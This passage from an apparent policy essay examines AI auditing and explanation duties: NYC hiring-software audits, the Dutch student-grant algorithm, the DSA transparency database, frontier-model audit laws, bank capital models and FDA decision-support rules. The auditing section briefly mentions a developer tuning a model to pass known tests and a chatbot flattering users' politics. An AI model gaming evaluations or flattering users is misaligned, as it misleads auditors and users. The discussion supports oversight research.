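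Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The city sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue under other discrimination laws. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish it. They also thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports fell below 0.8. This looks like selective publication, though the researchers could not prove it. One employer published an audit with two low ratios and then took it down. Groves and colleagues conducted the interviews, with 16 experts and practitioners, for *Auditing Work* (2024), which concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

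Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. They found reports for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier results than it appears to, because one audit can report dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to count. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, the kind of combination that mattered in the General Motors case, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. The law requires employers to report results for combinations of race and sex, but it lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

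Many of the audits were weak evidence about the software. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group would look worst, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is very unlikely, and under a more realistic assumption the figure was 28%. About three quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but the law lets employers pool their data, so an employer could publish an audit based almost entirely on other companies' applicants. Some audits used invented data. At least one generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function, and a job seeker who read only the ratios could not tell that they didn't measure the software.

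### Who acted on the New York audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. It relied mostly on complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant has to know that the employer used such software and suspect that the employer skipped the audit, which is hard when the employer has published nothing. In June 2025 the department's head told the city council that few complaints had come in. She added in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work.

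New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also found only one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

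The auditors Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's. They report that the department had taken few enforcement actions and had not checked whether employers fixed the problems. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found, although it might look into some.

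The department has become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new data analysis division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decision-making. The audits might therefore matter more in future, even if the law requiring them does not change.

### An audit that led to repayments

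From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to decide which students to check for fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some lie about where they live. The algorithm assigned risk points based on age, type of course and distance from the parents' home. Journalists reported in 2023 that the checks mostly caught students from migrant families, and audits confirmed that the process had singled them out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit that covered more than 250,000 students. The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

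Anyone could have understood the points system, and it did not mention migration. Only a comparison of how it treated different groups revealed the pattern, so the case favours audits over explanations. But other factors also contributed to the repayments: the press had already publicised the problem, the agency cooperated, and parliament could question the minister. The case has all the parts of an accountability relationship that Bovens describes, including consequences. A New York employer faces less pressure at each of these points and can often choose whether anyone sees the audit.

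### Hundreds of millions of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires explanations on a much larger scale. When an online platform removes someone's post or suspends their account, Article 17 requires it to send them a "clear and specific statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists what the statement must include: the restriction, the facts behind it, whether the platform used automation, the law or rule the post broke, and how the person can challenge the decision. The platform also files a copy, without personal data, in a public database run by the European Commission, so the user's explanation also serves as public documentation.

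The DSA Transparency Database opened in September 2023. In its first 100 days, the eight largest social media platforms filed about 353 million statements, or roughly 40 every second, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). People can read only a tiny sample of these, so their value depends on whether the standard fields are accurate enough for researchers to analyse in bulk. The study found that many fields were not. Platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and much of what they filed was inconsistent, with X (formerly Twitter) the worst. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

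That difference might mean that TikTok removes far more, that the two companies count decisions differently or that X reports too little. The database doesn't contain the posts themselves, so a researcher can't check whether a post was, say, hate speech. These studies cover the first months, when platforms were still setting up their reporting, but *Record Sufficiency* also cites research showing large differences in what platforms submit.

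Platforms that fail to file can be investigated and penalised, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification ticks, a poor register of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, not for failing to file. Still, the database let outsiders compare what platforms filed with what those platforms had published elsewhere and find contradictions, which a user could not do from a single statement.

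### Disclosure without a law

Companies disclose less when nobody can compel them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, on how much they reveal about matters such as training data and testing. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition assessed some companies for the first time and used some new, more demanding indicators, which may explain part of the fall.

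The rise in 2024 may also partly reflect which companies took part. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored only the 14 developers that supplied reports, out of 19 contacted. Companies willing to fill in a long form about their openness are probably more open than the rest. But the exercise did prompt some of them to publish information they had previously kept private.

An index can embarrass a company but cannot penalise it. Five of the biggest American developers ranked in the middle of the 2025 index, and the researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies tended to publish test results but said much less about how they had tested or whether outsiders could repeat the tests, and results that nobody can check are of little use to readers.

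### What auditors can see

The more an auditor can see of a system, the more kinds of fault she can find. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. For the employer's hiring software, the main three might work like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Enter applications and read the scores | Changing a man's name to a woman's lowers the score |
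| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal calculations | The model infers applicants' sex from their hobbies |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, design documents and the developer's own tests | The developer trained it on the choices of managers who rarely hired women, and knew about the gap |

Black-box tests find only the faults exposed by the inputs an auditor thinks to try, and they can't prove that a model has no faults because nobody can try every input. If the developer knows the tests in advance, it can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to flatter users' political views. An auditor with black-box access could try many conversations and find nothing suspicious. With white-box access, she could check whether the model internally represents a user's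 politics. If it doesn't, it can hardly be tailoring its answers to them.

Casper and colleagues accept that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. White-box access is also less useful for a bank's scorecard than for a large neural network, because the scorecard's points are already visible. For decisions about loans and jobs, the outside-the-box information probably matters most. An auditor who knows that a developer used managers' past choices as its measure of a good employee knows where to look for problems and can hold the developer responsible for choosing that measure.

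Most employers in New York City rent their hiring software, and Lucas Wright and colleagues note that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the supplier's training data or the inner workings of the product. The city's law places its duties on employers because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. Employers must therefore answer for systems they know less about than the suppliers do.

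Developers object that wider access for auditors could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk. An auditor can work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, or send tests to the developer's computers without holding a copy of the model. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and can face penalties for breaking them. These precedents suggest that secrecy justifies controlling an auditor's access more than refusing it. However, a small employer's auditor could hardly afford such arrangements.

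### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor with no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient. The law allows many choices, such as which period of data to use and how to group applicants, so an auditor can favour a client without lying. Gerchick and colleagues found that three firms had produced more than half of the audit reports. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, including tools for which most applicants' race or sex was missing from the data. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

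Employers might not publish the failures, so this does not prove leniency. Better evidence comes from outside AI. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

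The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much it mattered who paid the auditors. Rechecking may explain much of the effect, and it is easier to recheck the smoke from a chimney than a judgement about fairness. Still, any of these measures could be used for hiring software. A city could assign auditors from an approved list, collect a fee from employers to pay them, and repeat a few of their calculations each year. New York's comptroller did something like this last step with 32 companies and found far more problems than the department had.

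### Audits of frontier developers

American states have started to apply similar ideas to companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. Their laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than unfair refusals of loans or jobs. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they will assess and reduce these risks. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

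Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes conditions that address some of the problems seen in New York City. The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report must explain its methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it, so it can't simply withhold an unfavourable report. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

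The audits will check whether companies kept to their own published frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so developers also write the criteria. Companies that promise less will find it easier to pass, which could encourage vaguer promises. But the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

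Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law, so enforcement depends on whether that office acts. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law has the same restriction. The Illinois attorney general will receive a redacted version of each audit report, while the developer keeps the full one.

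## How much explanation duties cost and delay

Explanations, records and audits all take time and money. A bank that refuses a loan could bear four burdens, though critics usually treat them as one. It has to compute an explanation, and its staff have to write and review documents about the model. It may also give up a more accurate model that it cannot explain, or make its decision too late to be useful.

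| Burden | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Computing an explanation | Measured, and usually small |
| Writing and reviewing documents | Official estimates that rest on assumed hours |
| Leaving a better model unused | Accuracy gaps measured, but nobody has counted the unused models |
| Missing the moment for a decision | Extra seconds measured in experiments, but harm from delay mostly asserted |

Explaining a decision costs more in staff time than in computing. Hwang and colleagues needed about ten seconds per applicant for SHAP. At that speed, a graphics processor rented for $3 an hour would cost less than one cent per applicant, and repeating the calculation 25 times would cost about 20 cents. An employee on $30 an hour who spends ten minutes checking the letter costs the bank $5.

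### Models that banks may not use

The clearest restrictions on unexplained models concern bank capital, the shareholders' money that must be available to absorb losses. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a supervisor lets a bank estimate its own risks, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and a standard formula converts the estimates into a capital requirement. For a £200,000 mortgage on which the bank would lose 20% after a default, raising the estimated default probability from 1% to 1.4% raises the required capital from about £4,000 to about £5,000. A bank therefore gains from a model that makes its loans look safer than they are, so supervisors have good reason to be stricter here than elsewhere.

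Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recount that in 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, objected to any black box "not well understood by bank personnel". They also cite a 2024 report by the Dutch central bank and the Dutch markets authority on the requirement that a capital model's results be "plausible and intuitive". The supervisors pointed out that AI can produce unintuitive results that estimate risk better than traditional models do.

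That requirement can exclude both mistakes and discoveries. It would have stopped the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, at least until someone worked out why it did so. It might also stop a bank from using a real but surprising pattern, for example that people who sometimes use a small overdraft repay more reliably than people who never do.

European supervisors have not banned machine learning from capital models. The European Banking Authority's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a follow-up to a consultation that began in 2021, discusses the trade-off between performance and explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the authority asked banks to balance the two and avoid unnecessary complexity. Management Solutions' *Follow-up report on Machine Learning for IRB models* summarises what banks told the authority. Those that used machine learning did so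 for only some steps, mostly estimating default probabilities. They had difficulty interpreting the models, but they also faced statistical problems and a shortage of skills, so explainability was not the only reason for the limited use.

At least one large bank, Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk. Other firms use it in supporting roles. The European Banking Authority's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* quotes a respondent that used it to create new inputs and to look for patterns that a finished model had missed. The respondent asked regulators which constraints, if any, applied to such uses. This uncertainty could deter a cautious bank even where no rule forbids the use.

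The restrictions can also affect loan applicants. EU law expects the ratings a bank uses to calculate its capital requirements to play an essential part in approving credit, so a bank that can't use a model for that calculation has less reason to build it for lending. In *Machine Learning and IRB Capital Requirements*, Hurlin and Pérignon (2023) explain that supporters of these models think the restrictions prevent better measurement of credit risk and loans to people whom banks now exclude. They also describe the opposing fear that opaque internal models could make the financial system less stable.

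Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a supervisor could allow complex capital models only for certain kinds of loan, or raise the minimum capital a bank must hold regardless of what its own model calculates. The higher minimum is attractive because it limits the damage from a model that understates risk, even if nobody understands the model, but it also limits the benefit to a bank of using an accurate one.

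### What firms report about explainability

Surveys show that explainability worries financial firms, but not that it keeps many good models out of use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms in 2024. About half only partly understood the AI they were using, largely because they had bought it from other companies. The firms named data protection as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models, followed by a shortage of skills.

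A 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the accounting firm EY found that explainability was the top issue in firms' discussions with regulators about AI. That does not mean it stopped many projects. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*, a report on a request for information that American regulators issued in 2021, described bankers' fear that the questions would stifle promising models. This was a prediction, since the regulators had only asked questions at that point.

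Some rules exclude models outright. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a purchased model they do not fully understand is not fit for purpose, whereas American and Japanese supervisors have let banks adjust their checks when a supplier withholds information. Comparing banks under the two approaches could show how much the stricter rule costs, but none of these surveys did so. Houston's school district gave up a model partly because of legal demands, but the obstacle there was that nobody could check the scores.

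The loss from explanation rules that keep lenders from using a complex model depends on how many more mistakes a simpler model makes and how many lenders use the simpler one because of the rules. Blattner and colleagues estimated the additional mistakes for a five-input formula. Nobody knows how many lenders use such a formula because of the rules, rather than because it is cheaper or they have too little data for anything better.

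### How California's estimate fell by 83%

California has published unusually detailed figures on the cost of paperwork. Its privacy agency drafted rules that would let people learn how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them, such as whether to hire them, and in many cases opt out. State law requires an economic assessment of major regulations, so the agency commissioned one from a consultancy, Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, and two economists at California State University, Sacramento.

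Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, put the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $835 million. They assumed that each business would need four to six hours of a software developer's time a day for 60 working days, which at $91.14 an hour comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. They didn't know how many businesses the rules would cover, so they averaged the total costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. They based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on experts' estimates for other parts of the package, not on timings of businesses doing the work.

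The agency then narrowed the rules. After the changes, it estimated that the rules on automated decisions would cost $143 million in the first year, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations*.

| | First estimate, 2024 | Revised estimate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Outside economists hired by the agency | The agency |
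| Businesses covered | Average of three scenarios, about 30,500 | 5,233 |
| Cost per business in the first year | About $27,300 | About $27,300 |
| Total in the first year | $835 million | $143 million |

The cost per business in the last column is the revised total divided by the number of businesses. It matches the first estimate, so all of the 83% saving that Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports can come from assuming that fewer businesses have to comply. The California Privacy Protection Agency based the new number, 10% of businesses, on its own "knowledge and expertise". We can learn almost nothing from the lower total about what it costs to explain a decision.

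The agency achieved the reduction mainly by narrowing what the rules cover. The final rules apply only to technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only when a business uses it for a significant decision. The agency dropped separate duties for extensive profiling and for training AI systems. It also dropped a requirement that businesses check whether technology that identifies or profiles people by their bodies works as intended and does not discriminate. Finally, it deleted a notice that would have told people, within 15 days of an adverse decision, that a machine had made it and that they could ask how. To know she can ask, a rejected job applicant will now have to remember the general notice she saw before the business used the system.

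A person subject to a covered decision can still ask for an explanation. The business must tell them enough about the system's logic to understand how it processed their information, and must say how the business used the result, but it need not reveal trade secrets. The agency kept most of what an explanation must contain, but reduced the number of decisions that require one and removed the prompt that would have led people to ask.

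The estimated cost of $27,300 works out to about $27 per decision for a business that makes 1,000 automated decisions in the year, and about 27 cents for one that makes 100,000. The rules take effect for automated decisions on 1 January 2027, so the estimate cannot yet be compared with actual costs.

### Benefits that nobody counted

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives ten-year costs of $4.8 billion and benefits of $282 billion for the California rules. Both totals cover the whole package, which includes rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and changes to older privacy rules. The rules on automated decisions account for $448 million of the costs, or 9%, and none of the estimated benefits, because the agency put a value only on the cybercrime that the audits and risk assessments would prevent.

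That value is also hard to believe. It reaches $111 billion in the tenth year, while victims in California reported losses of nearly $2.2 billion to the FBI in 2023. Many victims never report a crime, and losses have been growing, but these factors would have to explain a fiftyfold difference. The estimated ten-year benefits also rose from $186 billion to $282 billion after the agency weakened the requirements and delayed some of the audits.

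Business groups argue that the cost estimates are too low. A critique published by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, called the first estimate "seriously understated", partly because it assumed too few businesses and left out how companies and consumers would react. The second point is fair, since a business might stop using a helpful system to avoid the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also thinks $143 million is much too low, but it cites the $335 billion invested in AI between 2013 and 2023, which is not evidence of what a notice costs.

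A proper comparison would include the wrong decisions that explanations help people reverse, but no one involved tried to estimate these. Leaving them out favours critics of the rules if readers look only at the automated-decision costs, but it favours supporters if they look at the total for the package.

### When a doctor has no time to check

Delay matters most in emergencies, and American medical regulation deals with it in an unusual way. A company that sells software classed as a medical device may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

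1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a professional with recommendations and does not direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

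An explanation is therefore a way to avoid regulation. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the company document in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, which data it used, and how well the software performed in clinical studies. To explain each recommendation, the software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing.

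Software for urgent decisions can't qualify for exemption from FDA device regulation, however well the company explains it, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the explanation. The FDA also expects people under pressure to follow automated suggestions more readily. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking and blood tests could be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours could not.

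In emergencies, the agency relies on its powers over devices, including review before sale where that applies, instead of making a doctor stop to read an explanation. London would probably approve, since he wants regulators to judge medical software by its tested performance. Any delay falls on the company before the software reaches the hospital, and patients may wait longer for a useful program. The guidance contains no estimate of that wait or the harm it causes.

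Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the January 2026 revision was not a fundamental shift, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The 2022 version had excluded urgent decisions under the third condition, and critics objected that the law contained no such limit. The revision keeps this exclusion but moves it to the fourth condition, where it fits better. FDA still has not defined "time-critical", a term that National Law Review thinks could cover many health care settings.

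The revision did ease one burden, the 2022 version's requirement that software offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, if that is the only clinically appropriate choice and the software meets the other conditions. It also tells companies to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the doctor. Both changes make the recommendation quicker to check.

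Breast-screening software such as Transpara does not benefit from any of this because it analyses images and therefore fails the first condition, whatever explanation it provides.

### Procedure inside government

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley extends the complaint to the procedures that public agencies must follow in general. He thinks American lawyers put too much faith in procedure as a source of legitimacy and as protection against powerful interests that might capture an agency. An agency also loses legitimacy when it fails to do its job, he argues, and procedures often help the powerful, because a large company can afford to comment on every draft and challenge every omission in court. Bagley would keep some procedure, but he wants lawyers to assess the burden of each requirement and remove those that do more harm than good.

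Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, applies a similar argument to AI in *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (2024). The title refers to how rules become more rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. For example, a law might require agencies to explain automated decisions clearly. A department could turn this into a template, an agency's lawyers could insist on approving every change to it, and a contractor could refuse to alter one sentence without a new agreement. Each would be acting sensibly, because an official is more likely to get into trouble for breaking a rule than for failing to help anyone. Pahlka fears that agencies will respond to rules on AI by not using it, and she puts more hope in hiring people who can use it well.

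In March 2024 the White House told federal agencies to assess, test and monitor AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to stop using any system that did not comply by December unless the agency obtained an extension or a waiver. The White House replaced that policy the following year, so there was little time to learn whether it kept useful systems out of service.

Bagley's and Pahlka's arguments are more persuasive about procedure in general than about explanations. Bagley is mainly concerned with how agencies make rules, a process that a company's lawyers can delay for years. A benefits claimant who asks why her payment stopped has no such power. Neither Bagley nor Pahlka measures how much of an agency's delay comes from explaining automated decisions.

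The strongest evidence against objections about cost and delay comes from agencies that acted quickly with too few checks. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the system had found fraud without human involvement, and 93% of the findings were wrong. The agency had sent people questionnaires that did not state why it suspected them, and it could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount. A short explanation, such as the employer's record that contradicted the claim, would have told people what they needed to respond to. It would have cost very little compared with the repayments and lawsuits that followed.

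In 2014, before Australia began its scheme that averaged people's yearly income, government lawyers warned that the method was not lawful without new legislation. The government went ahead, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. The existing procedure had produced the right answer, but officials could ignore it. A person with the power to stop the scheme might have helped more than another form, which would not have helped at all.

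These cases show that agencies can do harm by acting quickly as well as by delaying. An agency can harm someone with a valid claim by paying her three months late or by accusing her of fraud within seconds. The cases don't refute Bagley, who would ask which procedure would have prevented the harm and what burdens it would have created elsewhere.

### A model in which explanations harm consumers

In *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), Behnam Mohammadi and colleagues use an economic model with two competing, profit-seeking firms, varied consumers, and a policymaker who wants to maximize total welfare. They find that requiring full transparency can hurt firms as well as the consumers it is meant to help, and that a duty to explain may be redundant because firms may choose to explain anyway.

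A simple example shows how a duty to explain could reduce customers' average gain. Suppose that explaining a loan decision fully costs £15, including any loss of accuracy, and that competition forces lenders to charge only what they spend. Half of all customers value the explanation at £30 and half at £5. Without a rule, one lender offers explanations for £15 extra and another offers cheaper loans without them. Customers in the first group gain £15 each and those in the second neither gain nor lose, so the average gain is £7.50. If the law makes both lenders explain, customers in the second group pay £15 for something worth £5 to them and lose £10 each, and the average gain falls to £2.50.

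The duty would still be worthwhile if explanations had enough benefits that customers left out of their valuations. In general, it raises total welfare when

s > p × (c − v)

where s is the extra benefit per customer from extending explanations to everyone, p is the share of customers who would not have bought one, c is the cost of an explanation and v is what those customers think it is worth. Here the right side is 0.5 × (15 − 5), so the extra benefit has to exceed £5 per customer.

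There is reason to expect extra benefits in the decisions that explanation laws cover. People choose a lender before they know whether it will refuse them, and most of them probably don't expect a mistake. The Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports suggests that many people are wrong about that. One person's complaint can also expose a fault that affects thousands of others, as it might have done in Michigan.

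Customers would also need to recognise a good explanation. Few could tell a letter that accurately explained a decision from one that was merely reassuring, so firms would compete to produce the cheapest letter that sounded convincing.

The cost, c, is also uncertain. If a readable model predicts almost as well as a black box, c may be only the cost of sending a letter, and the duty does little harm even to people who don't want an explanation. If the readable model is much worse, everyone is harmed through higher interest rates or wrong refusals. Mohammadi and colleagues' result about *full* transparency also applies only loosely to existing American and European law, which demands much less.

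Finally, the argument depends on consumers being able to go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes a shop's unexplained recommendations can use another shop, but a benefits claimant has only one agency to apply to, and a job applicant may find that most employers use the same software. This kind of market model is therefore least reliable for the institutions that Vredenburgh's argument covers.

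## Laws and proposals that limit explanation duties

A lender can easily explain a scorecard, but explaining a neural network may mean giving up some accuracy, so a single explanation standard for every model is hard to defend. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed relaxing the standard for some models in exchange for other safeguards. The governments that reduced explanation duties in 2026 mostly required nothing in return.

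### Matching the duty to the risk

Banks already give their models risk ratings, which determine how often and how thoroughly validators check each model. A rating depends on how much the bank relies on the model, how it could affect customers, how complex it is, and how uncertain its data and assumptions are. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose using the same ratings to decide how much explanation to require. The highest standards would apply where a bank has to justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where a mistake could cost a lot of money.

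Opacity itself raises a model's rating, and the British bank regulator lists it among the factors that make a model complex. The models that are hardest to explain would therefore still face the strongest demands.

If a model is risky partly because nobody understands it, validators should examine it more closely. This becomes a problem when they only keep asking for an explanation that nobody can give. They can instead change the inputs and measure how the output changes, or compare the model with a competing one. American guidance from 2011 suggested relying more on such tests when a supplier would not reveal how its model worked.

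International insurance supervisors have also suggested using complex models to test and fine-tune traditional ones without replacing them. An insurer could then learn from patterns found with the complex model and still set prices with a formula its staff can understand.

### One waiver decision

An explainability waiver would go further and let the complex model make the decisions. Suppose a bank wants to replace its readable model for personal loans with a black box. The bank requires repeated runs of its explanation method to give the same main reason for a refusal at least 95% of the time, and it requires every counterfactual to lead to an approval when staff enter it into the model. These standards and the results below are invented.

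Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would consider a waiver only if the model falls slightly short. The bank's black box gives the same main reason 92% of the time and passes the counterfactual test, so a supervisor could reasonably call the gap small. One of the neural networks Hwang and colleagues tested would fall far short.

The model's performance must also be "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The bank tests both models under different conditions and reports these numbers of wrong decisions per 100,000 applications:

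| | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Recent applicants | 17,600 | 16,800 |
| Applicants in a region the bank is entering | 18,900 | 18,000 |
| Applicants during the last recession | 21,500 | 21,900 |

The black box makes 800 fewer mistakes in the first test and 900 fewer in the second, but 400 more in the recession. Its advantage is therefore ambiguous, and the supervisor should refuse the waiver as it stands.

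The bank could respond by proposing a circuit breaker, a mechanism that automatically stops a model in extreme or unexpected conditions. The bank would return to the readable model if missed payments rose past a set level. It would have to show that this trigger would have worked early enough in the last recession, because economists usually confirm a recession months after it has begun. If the trigger works, the bank gets the black box's accuracy in normal times and loses little in bad times.

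The supervisor should also check that the bank compared its black box with a good readable model rather than one as crude as the five-input formula that Blattner and colleagues tested.

The supervisor would next consider the risk of the use. Wrongly refusing a personal loan usually does less harm than wrongly refusing a mortgage, so the supervisor might grant the waiver for small loans first. It would then decide which safeguards to require. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest stability tests, human oversight, constant monitoring of the model's outputs and better control of its data, with outsiders running some of the tests. To be able to switch the model off quickly, the bank would in practice also have to pay to keep the readable model up to date.

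A stability test can show that the model treats similar applicants alike, but the model can still be consistently wrong. Monitoring gives early warning of sudden changes, though the bank may wait years to learn who defaults. Human oversight is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because reviewers in experiments missed many mistakes even when they had explanations.

A bank supervisor can waive its own standard for models, but an American lender would still have to send the applicant specific and accurate reasons under Regulation B. The 8% of cases in which the main reason changes therefore need a closer look. If the top two reasons swap places, the notice will still list both, but if a reason drops out of the notice, the bank has a legal problem that a waiver would not solve. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that guidelines on model risk generally leave out a bank's responsibilities to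 customers, and think these should be added.

### Waivers for capital models

The proposal would allow less freedom for models that calculate a bank's capital, because a bank gains whenever the model makes its loans look safer. It would make the existing "output floor" stricter. Under the international Basel III standards, this floor prevents a bank's own models from reducing its risk total below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

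Suppose the standard method requires £10 million of capital for a group of loans, and the bank's black-box model calculates £6 million. If the 72.5% floor applied to those loans alone, the bank would have to hold £7.25 million. A stricter floor of 85% would raise that to £8.5 million. The bank would still hold £1.5 million less capital than under the standard method, so it would have some reason to build a model, but it would gain nothing by lowering the model's estimate further.

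This depends on supervisors who can judge the evidence. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training them will be hard, because even a readable model can be difficult to understand. A supervisor who can't judge the evidence would have to either trust the bank's tests or refuse every application.

### American banks no longer need a waiver

On 17 April 2026, American regulators gave banks more freedom by replacing SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of experience and industry feedback, advances in modelling, and a wish to fit the checks to each bank's size and risks.

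The new guidance keeps most of SR 11-7's advice about testing, validating and monitoring models, but the OCC told banks that ignoring the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Although SR 11-7 was also only guidance, banks generally treated it as something their examiners expected them to follow.

The regulators also narrowed the guidance's reach. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they depend heavily on models or do unusual business. They excluded software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank that took Robbins's advice and had a programmer write out its lending rules might fall outside the guidance. The OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how its examiners should assess credit-scoring models, along with an appendix on compliance.

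The most debatable exclusion covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators excluded these models as "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason has some merit. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and often there is no agreed right answer to test it against, so methods designed for credit scores fit it badly. But novelty is also a reason to want guidance. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications now has guidance for its credit-scoring model but none for the language model, even though the summaries determine what the loan officer reads about the applicant.

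In April the regulators said they would soon publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds. They would use it only to put questions to the industry and the public, so any new guidance would have to come later.

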